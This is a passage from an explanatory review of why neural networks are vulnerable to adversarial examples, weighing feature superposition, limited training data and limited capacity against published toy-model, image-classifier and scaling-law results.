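where *W<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. With three features and two dimensions, dropping one feature costs 1. The triangle leaves nothing out, but its interference costs 6 × ¼ = 1.5. Shortening all three directions brings the total down to 1 at best, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition. With a ReLU, negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is present, and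 superposition becomes worthwhile for sparse features.

Elhage and colleagues then attacked networks trained on data of varying sparsity, changing each input by up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data may not reduce this vulnerability, because superposition is optimal even with unlimited sparse data.

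Elhage and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduced superposition, though removing it completely required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because good explanations that didn't involve it already existed.

### A classifier with known answers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to classification. In its artificial task, each input contains some numbers as evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. These networks were more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs.

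In this task, anyone can recompute the right answer after an attack. This let Stevinson and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer. With photographs, researchers usually have to assume that a small change leaves the right answer the same.

Some mistakes are unavoidable in this task if there are at least two more classes than dimensions. Suppose there are four classes, with one number of evidence each, and two dimensions:

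1. The first layer turns four numbers into two, so there are at least two independent patterns of change in the evidence that don't affect its output.
2. At least one of these patterns changes the evidence for some classes more than for others.
3. Start with evidence of 0.5 for every class and add a little of this pattern. The right answer is now a class that gained the most.
4. Subtract the pattern instead, and the right answer is a different class.
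5. The layer's output is the same in both cases, so the network gives the same answer and is wrong at least once.

This resembles the first three steps of the incompressibility conjecture, but the limit is the number of dimensions in a layer instead of the number of bits in the parameters. The correct rule, "choose the class with the most evidence", is very short. Adding parameters after the narrow layer wouldn't help, because that layer has already lost the information. The argument doesn't show that the mistakes lie close to ordinary inputs, so experiments have to show that.

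Overlap doesn't always cause mistakes. With three classes in two dimensions, the network can point the class directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The score for each class is 1.5 times its evidence minus half the total evidence. Since every score loses the same amount, the class with the most evidence always gets the highest score, and the classifier has no adversarial examples. Interference causes errors in this task only when it affects some classes more than others.

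Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition by changing the number of classes per dimension. With one class per dimension, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no successes at any budget they tried. They also measured robust accuracy for a budget of 0.2:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
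| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% even though no attack succeeded there, possibly because robust accuracy also counts as errors the inputs that the network got wrong without an attack. The columns further right have more classes as well as more superposition. With more classes, the second-highest class score tends to be closer to the highest, which makes the task harder for any classifier, so part of the decline may not be caused by overlap.

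Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and found the same decline. With one class per dimension, their networks had a robust accuracy of 100% in two dimensions and 97.3% in five. Some other figures differed considerably from the original ones. With two classes per dimension in five dimensions, they measured 70.5% instead of the original 87.2%, and attributed the difference to a stronger attack. The benefit of a wider layer was also less clear, because robust accuracy with three classes per dimension was about 50% in both two and five dimensions. They did not repeat the experiments on image classifiers.

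### Does the arrangement of features predict the attack?

In the toy classifier, a formula gives the most efficient way to raise the score of a target class *t* compared with the correct class *s*:

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

Here *W<sub>e</sub>* is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and *w<sub>t</sub>* and *w<sub>s</sub>* are the directions of the two classes. The adversary should change each piece of evidence according to how well that evidence's direction lines up with the difference between the two class directions.

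For example, suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (1, −1)/√2. The best attack to make the network choose class 2 over class 1 raises the evidence for class 2 by 1 unit, lowers the evidence for class 1 by 1 unit, and lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.4 units. The largest change is to class 3, which seems unrelated to the attack. Lowering the evidence for class 3 works because that evidence adds to the score of class 1 and subtracts from the score of class 2. If class 3 had the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead, its evidence would help both classes equally, and the best attack would not change it.

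Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the changes a gradient attack made. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes, it was about 0.

This close match is only weak evidence that superposition makes the network vulnerable, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores. A gradient attack on any linear network should roughly follow it, whether or not the features overlap. In a replication of the experiments, attacks matched the formula even with one class per dimension, although those attacks failed to change the network's answer. The change in attack success rate as overlap increases is better evidence for the role of superposition.

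### Why attacks transfer

An attack designed for one network often fools a separately trained network. Superposition could explain this if both networks arrange their features the same way. Only the angles between feature directions need to match, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change their dot products, and so doesn't change the best attack.

The angles depend partly on the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks preferred perpendicular directions for features that often appear together, and opposite directions for features that never do. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together, trained several networks on each kind of data, and tested the attacks from one network on another:

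| Training data | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The repeat experiments showed the same trend, though with different magnitudes. In some narrow networks, linked features moved towards each other instead of becoming perpendicular. Language models may share interference patterns too. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that interventions based on patterns common to two small models also changed the behavior of larger ones.

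These transfer rates come from the toy classifier. A rival explanation is that different networks learn the same fragile but predictive patterns from their data. We would then also expect more transfer when the training data has more structure in common. An observation by Stevinson and colleagues suggests a way to separate the two explanations. When they started from an image model already trained on millions of photographs, the ten classes ended up almost evenly spaced, but in a different order each time. If the arrangement of classes in the final layer controls transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks.

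### Image classifiers

Many networks in use have more outputs than dimensions in their last hidden layer. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 1,000 outputs, one for each ImageNet class, but only 512 dimensions in that layer. The language model Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and 4,096 dimensions.

To test larger networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They added a narrow layer just before the final scores and varied its width. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For each successful attack, they measured how much the pixel changes pushed the network towards each class and compared this with the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the correct class and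 the class the network chose.

| Width of the narrow layer | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation between attack and overlaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

In one example, the attack made the network mistake a truck for a car. It also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. A ResNet-50 classifier that was at least 94% accurate at every width showed the same trend, so the correlation doesn't depend on poor accuracy on unperturbed images.

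The narrowest network should show a high correlation because all ten of its scores depend on just two numbers. Any attack that changes those numbers has to move all ten scores in a related way, whatever made the numbers easy to change.

Accuracy under attack is more informative, and it hardly depends on width. But when Stevinson and colleagues tested the networks on images with blur, noise and other ordinary distortions, accuracy rose from 50.2% in the narrowest network to 77.2% in the widest. They concluded that the vulnerability to attacks isn't just a general effect of low capacity.

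But the same figures are evidence against superposition in the final layer being the main cause. As the layer widened from 2 to 10 dimensions, the average size of the overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Ten evenly spaced directions would have an overlap of 0.11, and that arrangement is as harmless as the triangle. So the widest network probably had very little harmful interference between its classes, yet the attack still reduced its accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%.

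Features could still interfere in earlier layers, where they are much harder to identify. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. They expect it to matter more in some networks than in others, because an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

They also trained vision transformers without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common training method that keeps parameters small, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks can therefore develop a bottleneck that nobody designed. For the same reason as before, though, we can't tell from the correlation how much of the vulnerability came from the bottleneck.

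### The case for superposition as the main cause

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. They tested whether changing superposition affects robustness, then whether changing robustness affects superposition.

For the first test, they trained 30 networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, each compressing 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by varying the share of features present in each input from 100% down to 10%. Networks trained on sparser features packed more features into each dimension and were more vulnerable to attack. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

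The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so that each feature interfered with only one other. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements are more vulnerable than others even when the number of features per dimension is the same.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, which could affect the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with sparse features look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active, so the true effect may be larger than they measured.

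For the second test, they trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In the pair they examined most closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so adversarial training probably changed something else too.

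There was no known way to control superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only test whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with versions that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few features at a time from a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

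Alternatively, a robust network's activations may vary in fewer ways, which could make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap just as much.

They also counted how many features were active before and after an attack. In the last stage of the ordinary network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 after a strong attack with many gradient steps, but only to 128 after a weaker, single-step attack. The jump to 351 fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. It could also mean that strongly attacked images are so unlike the autoencoder's training data that the autoencoder needs more features to describe them.

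*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping features that help on ordinary data but are easy for an adversary to change. With fewer features to represent, the network needs less superposition. The dropped features had more interference on average than those it kept. If this explanation is right, the reduction in superposition could be a side effect of dropping fragile features rather than the cause of the network's robustness.

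### Robust networks with more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread across its features. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is feature *i*'s share of the total activity, the number of effective features is

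$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4 effective features. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as only about 1.2. Dividing the effective number of features, *F*, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy networks where the true amount of superposition was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

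Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of various sizes against attacks of increasing strength. The results depended on how hard the task was and how much room the network had:

- **Number of classes.** On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, networks that had to distinguish only two classes gained features, in some cases doubling them. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%.
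- **Size of a simple network.** Networks with a single layer of 8 neurons lost features on every digit task. Those with 512 neurons gained features, even with ten classes.
- **Depth within a larger network.** In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gains in the deep layers disappeared.

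Bereska and colleagues call the two patterns "abundance" and "scarcity". In abundance, a network has room to spare and adds features that help it resist attacks. In scarcity, a network doesn't have enough room and drops some features, which may let it separate the others more cleanly. The pattern has some exceptions, in which moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below its starting level.

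This could reconcile the results with those of Gorton and Lewis. Their ResNet-18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so it was probably short of capacity, while the same architecture has far more to spare on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The two studies also estimated superposition differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The results rule out the claim that a network always becomes robust by representing fewer features. They are less decisive about interference, because *F* doesn't measure the angles between features. A layer with 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have a neuron for each. Even with more features than neurons, a network could add features while arranging them so that the most important ones interfere less. Bereska and colleagues describe *F* as a proxy that is useful for comparing networks but unreliable as a literal count.

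The abundance pattern fits one part of the incompressibility conjecture. If networks with enough room become robust by adding features, a robust solution may contain more information than an ordinary one. But more effective features in a layer don't necessarily mean a longer description of the network, since a short program can compute many features.

### Separating overlap from capacity

Nobody has yet shown that reducing overlap makes a real network more robust when its capacity stays the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, points out that the strongest control by Stevinson and colleagues widens the layer until every class can have its own dimension. That removes the need for overlap but also gives the network more capacity.

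A better test would compare networks of the same size, some trained with a penalty for overlapping features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) is a partial step toward this test, using language models. It finds that features with less interference are easier to change individually, and asks whether making features closer to perpendicular would also protect against attacks.

If superposition is a major cause, the networks with the penalty should be harder to fool. However, a network could reduce overlap by dropping features, so researchers would need to check that it still performs as well on ordinary inputs and represents as many features as before.

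## Could the training data be the cause instead?

The training data probably accounts for many adversarial examples. A dataset can be large enough to learn an accurate rule from but too small to learn a robust one. It can also contain faint patterns that predict the right answer, and an adversary can fool a network that relies on these patterns by altering them. Both problems can arise even when the network has enough storage.

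### Accurate after one example

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two classes. Each class has a centre, which is a list of *d* numbers, and one centre is the other with every sign reversed. An input is the centre of its class plus random noise in every coordinate. Suppose *d* is 3,072, each coordinate of a centre is +1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a typical size of 4. A single coordinate then gives little information about the class, but all 3,072 together are enough to identify it.

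A learner who has seen one example can classify a new input by multiplying each of the input's coordinates by the same coordinate of the example, adding up the products and checking the sign. The example is mostly noise, but its noise is independent of the noise in the new input, so most of it cancels in the sum. If the example and the new input belong to the same class, the total is about 3,000, give or take about 900.

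Now let an adversary shift every coordinate by 0.5. The adversary can push against the template's noise as well as its signal, which lowers the total by about 5,000 and reverses the sign. Averaging several examples removes noise from the template and leaves less to push against:

| Examples averaged | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
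| 4 | practically 100% | about 74% |
| 10 | practically 100% | about 99.8% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap exists for every learning method, not just averaging. They let the noise grow in proportion to *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, so that one example still gives 99% accuracy. For a small budget ε, averaging then becomes robust after about ε²√*d* examples. With fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing under attack, however large the network, because the sample doesn't locate the centres precisely enough.

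The square root of *d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a full-size ImageNet one. If robust learning on CIFAR-10 took 55 times as many examples as the 50,000 in its training set, it would need about 2.8 million photographs. Nobody has shown that photographs follow this ratio, and a second task in the same paper shows how much the ratio depends on the data. The task resembles Nakkiran's with coordinates that are right 51% of the time. Linear rules again need more examples to become robust, but rules that first round each coordinate do not. Adding a rounding step also reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

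### A rule that exists but that nobody could learn

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves a far larger gap for a task much like Nakkiran's, in which a small extra number gives the answer unless an adversary erases it. Suppose the rest of the input is a string of 22 random bits, and a coin flip decides the answer for each of the 4.2 million possible strings. A learner with 50,000 examples has seen at most 1.2% of the strings. When the extra number is erased, it can only guess on the others, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. Yet a perfectly robust rule exists, and reading the extra number gives perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs. The number of examples needed for robust learning grows exponentially with the length of the string.

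A network could easily store this rule, because the table takes 4.2 million bits, which would fit into about 1.2 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. The theorem limits what anyone can learn from a sample, whereas the incompressibility conjecture is about what a network can store even if its designer knows every answer.

Description length connects the two limits. Suppose a robust rule for CIFAR-10 has a description of *S* bits, in a language chosen before anyone sees the data. There are about 2<sup>*S*</sup> candidates of that length. If *S* is below about 7,600, the union bound used for the task with hidden directions shows that the 50,000 training images almost certainly rule out every candidate that fails on more than 10% of inputs under attack. A network with 10 million parameters can store about 36 million bits, so a robust rule of a million bits would easily fit, but this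 argument couldn't guarantee that 50,000 images are enough to identify it.

The number of candidates also explains why *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* could prove that relatively few examples suffice. One version of that result assumes that the number of possible distributions is at most exponential in the dimension. Prach and Lampert's task has far more possible tables, 2 to the power of 4.2 million.

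Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that when a class of rules contains a perfectly robust one, robust learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension of the class, whatever changes the adversary is allowed to make. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) extends this to classes without a perfectly robust rule. In both cases, ordinary learning needs about as many examples as robust learning.

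But these theorems compare worst cases over all distributions. A class that contains every table on 22 bits has a VC dimension of at least 4.2 million, so learning an unknown table takes millions of examples with or without an adversary. Ordinary learning is easy in Prach and Lampert's task only because its distribution includes the extra number.

Montasser's method trains many models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Three models might each misclassify a different altered version of the same photograph, and the vote would still be right on all three. For some classes, no method that outputs a single rule from the class can succeed, however much data it has. The number of models to train can also grow exponentially with the VC dimension. This suggests that capacity may matter, since a vote takes more storage than any one of its models, but the lower bound is on the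 number of training runs, not the number of bits.

Both results also assume that the original label stays correct for every altered input. The 2023 thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* instead uses a definition in which the correct label can change if the adversary moves an input across the true boundary. Under that definition, the number of training examples needed can grow exponentially with the adversary's budget, even for simple rules and natural distributions.

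### Does more data help on photographs?

Networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly and still misclassify new images under attack. One such network, trained by Schmidt and colleagues, classified 87% of new images correctly without an attack and 47% with one.

Prach and Lampert varied the amount of training data for networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This limit let them prove a minimum robust accuracy instead of estimating it with attacks. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised provable robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while extra computing time helped much less. One network reached 61.7% for Euclidean changes of up to 0.14. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 95% would take about 100 times as many images, and probably more, because the gains shrink at high accuracy.

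Prach and Lampert's networks could also fit the training images almost perfectly under attack, so they conclude that capacity "is not the current bottleneck". They limit this conclusion to the amount of data now available and expect larger datasets to require larger models.

Other researchers have made networks more robust by adding pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the training data. If the generator learned only from the original photographs, its pictures can't contain information about the task that the photographs lacked. Any improvement must then come from presenting the same information in a form that training can use better. The apparent shortage of data may therefore partly be a weakness of training methods.

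### Patterns that people don't use

CIFAR-10 also contains faint patterns that are useful for classification. Prach and Lampert described the images by 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The first 512 directions contain about 98% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained without them still reached about 85% accuracy. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variation, and a network trained on them alone reached only 43% accuracy. When the researchers kept the first 16 directions and everything after the 512th, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

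Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had argued that such patterns are what adversaries exploit. They call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the right answer *y*, which is +1 or −1. It is robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training makes no distinction between robust and non-robust features, because both improve accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify images:

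1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture labelled "cat" may still look exactly like a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the alterations exploited nothing but quirks of the first network, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. It did much better, both there and on a simplified version of ImageNet:

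| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the last row is the stronger evidence. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" started as dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack and +0.1 after it. A new network can learn from that small shift. Goh found that visible features like this were enough for 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the random-target experiment. With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" might have started as a dog, so the visible features predict the wrong label. They gave only 6.8% accuracy,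 which is below chance.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue samples, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. Since the targets were random, visible traces may explain part of this accuracy. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 89% to 76% but raised it from 25% to 46% on images with blur, noise and similar distortions.

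Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, rebuilding each CIFAR-10 image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that this robustness was limited. For changes of up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, the network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 42%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. For changes of up to 8 levels, it had 2%, while the adversarially trained network had 62%. They also found that the network trained on rebuilt images had gone back to using non-robust features, so the rebuilding had probably not removed them all.

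### Features or bugs?

Some adversarial examples carry no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered images so that one network chose the target class while ten similar networks kept giving the right answer. The attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. It transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while a standard attack transferred 52.1% of the time.

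Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. Training on images from the standard attack gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary images, and training on the new kind gave 2.5%. With the new kind, the network learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. Even with the standard attack, its predictions matched the wrong labels more often (40.4%) than the right ones (23.7%). When Nakkiran limited changes by Euclidean distance instead, the predictions matched the right labels more often than the wrong ones, so how much a network relies on the hidden patterns depends on the attack.

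In another of Nakkiran's examples, the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. After one pass through the data, a network was also robust. After it had been trained until it fitted the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 made it fail on almost every image. The law of robustness is based on the same effect, in which memorizing noise makes a network steep.

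In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can also be bugs. But they claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because a bug-free network would still use fragile patterns that improve its accuracy.

How common is each kind? Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points. If an attack on the original hardly changed the copies' predictions, they counted it as a bug. The share of successful attacks that were bugs fell quickly as the budget grew:

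| Largest change, in brightness levels out of 255 | Successful attacks that were bugs |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

At 8 levels, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, nearly all successful standard attacks also affected the other networks. Attacks designed not to transfer were less stable than standard ones. Small rotations, crops and colour changes restored the right answer for 86% of them, but for under 5% of standard attacks.

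This method treats an effect shared by several networks as a pattern in the data, but networks could also share a flaw with no predictive value, such as similar interference between overlapping features. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the mislabelled-image experiments, where such a flaw wouldn't help a new network classify ordinary images. With fixed targets, training on standard attacks gave 33.4% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for training on non-transferring attacks.

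In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether these patterns should count as features. They extracted robust and non-robust features from a network trained with labels, then used them to train networks by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three had networks match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They tested what these last three methods had taught the networks by adding a simple classifier. On CIFAR-10, robust features preserved at least 79% of the accuracy that each method reached with natural images, while non-robust features preserved as little as 31%. Attacks also transferred well between network designs but poorly between training methods.

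Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Such features can still help predict labels, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues claimed. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains little from representing a pattern that hardly changes the picture, even if the pattern reliably distinguishes cats from dogs. But the result counts against the idea that any good learner would find the same non-robust features.

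### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions when the network's size stays the same. If there are too few examples, more photographs should improve robust accuracy on new images. If fragile patterns in the data cause the problem, removing them should make ordinary training produce a more robust network, and training on attacked images should help a new network classify ordinary ones. The incompressibility conjecture predicts a limit on robust accuracy that no dataset can raise. It also predicts that, once the dataset is large enough, the network will fail under attack even on its training images. It predicts none of the effects expected from the other explanations, and it gives no reason for separately trained networks to share mistakes, since each could leave out a different part of the rule.

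At the dataset sizes tested so far, the results fit the two data explanations better, but can't rule out a ceiling that would appear only with much more data.

All three explanations can also be true of one task. In tasks like Prach and Lampert's, which ones apply depends on how the string determines the answer:

| How the string determines the answer | Do 50,000 examples identify the rule? | Does the rule fit into 10 million parameters? |
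| --- | --- | --- |
| Table of coin flips for 22 bits | No | Yes |
| Table of coin flips for 100 bits | No | No |
| Cipher with a 256-bit key | Yes, though no efficient method is known | Yes |

In each case, the immediate cause of the failure is that the network relies on the extra number. The missing data or capacity matters only when someone tries to fix the network by making it ignore that number.

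Adversarial training is an attempt at this repair on photographs. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reports that on three image datasets, networks mostly learned non-robust features under ordinary training, while adversarial training suppressed those features and strengthened robust ones. The best adversarially trained networks still misclassify more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. Too little data, too little capacity or poor training methods could each explain these failures.

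## Do larger networks resist adversarial examples better?

Larger networks usually resist adversarial examples better if they were trained on such examples. Without that training, extra size helps only on some tasks, and a few larger language models were easier to fool than smaller ones. A well-trained small network can be more robust than one three times its size, so a lack of parameters is often not what limits robustness.

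### Two opposite predictions

If adversarial examples arise because networks lack the capacity to represent the correct rule, larger networks should resist them better, other things being equal. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (Balda, Behboodi and colleagues, 2019) mentions an early version of this idea, which attributed adversarial examples to networks being too inflexible for the difficulty of their task. A 2018 paper based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, attributed them to excess capacity instead.

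Excess capacity could make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, the answer carries only about 3.3 bits of information. A network with excess capacity can also respond to many details that have little to do with the answer, and an adversary can change each of them. Excess capacity also lets a network memorize wrong labels, and memorizing them made the network in Nakkiran's task with black and white images so fragile.

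Weight decay offers a rough test, because it keeps a network's parameters small without removing any. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, compared two networks that read house numbers in photographs, one trained with weight decay and one without. They measured how much information the network's answer *T* gives about the correct digit *Y*:

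$$I(T;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid T)$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the digit before seeing the network's answer, and *H*(*Y*|*T*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Without an attack, the ordinary network was 94% accurate and its answers carried 2.75 bits about the digit, compared with 90% and 2.50 bits for the network with weight decay.

One attack pushed every digit towards the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. As the attack grew stronger, the information about the original digit fell by about 0.75 bits in the ordinary network and, more gradually, by about 0.50 bits in the one with weight decay, then rose again. Once the attack turns every digit into the next, every answer is wrong but still identifies the original digit exactly. At that point the altered pictures also look like the new digit. Accuracy alone would not show that the information had recovered.

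The result fits the excess-capacity view, but weight decay also makes a network's output less sensitive to changes in its input, which could explain the improvement by itself. Galloway and colleagues did not vary the size of the network.

Both predictions could be true, because training determines how a network uses extra capacity. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered inputs, so a larger network may use its extra capacity to learn fragile patterns and memorize noise. Adversarial training penalizes both, so the network is more likely to use that capacity to learn a robust rule. Comparing networks of different sizes is therefore not very informative unless they were trained the same way.

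### Image classifiers

The clearest sign of a size threshold comes from the 2017 experiments by Madry and colleagues on handwritten digits, where robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters. Smaller networks stayed at about 10%, the accuracy of always answering with the same digit, so they had learned nothing useful from adversarial training. They may have been too small to represent a robust rule, or training may have failed to find one they could represent.

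Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied size much more systematically on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight networks of the same general design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on attacked pictures. Image generators supplied up to 100 million training pictures, so the networks saw almost every picture only once. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to the usual 8 brightness levels out of 255.

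For perfect synthetic pictures, their main formula for the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. With unlimited pictures, the second term disappears, but a network of fixed size still has a loss of *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *E*. That is the kind of ceiling that the incompressibility conjecture predicts. However, the formula assumes the ceiling from the start, and researchers use the same formula for language models trained without any adversary. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence that robustness in particular runs out of room.

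The trained networks are more informative. The previous record for this design was a robust accuracy of 70.69%, from a network with 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with only 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Since 79 million parameters are evidently enough for that accuracy, lack of capacity can't explain why the larger network scored lower.

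Scaling up both the network and the data improved resistance to adversarial examples. The best network, trained on 500 million pictures, reached 73.71% accuracy on adversarial examples, then a record on RobustBench, and 93.68% on ordinary pictures.

The formula predicts that further gains will be slow and level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. Their best network took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations. They found that with good training pictures, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. A billionfold increase in computation would therefore mean roughly 30,000 times as many parameters, or about ten trillion. The estimate extrapolates the trend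 across nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method could make it irrelevant.

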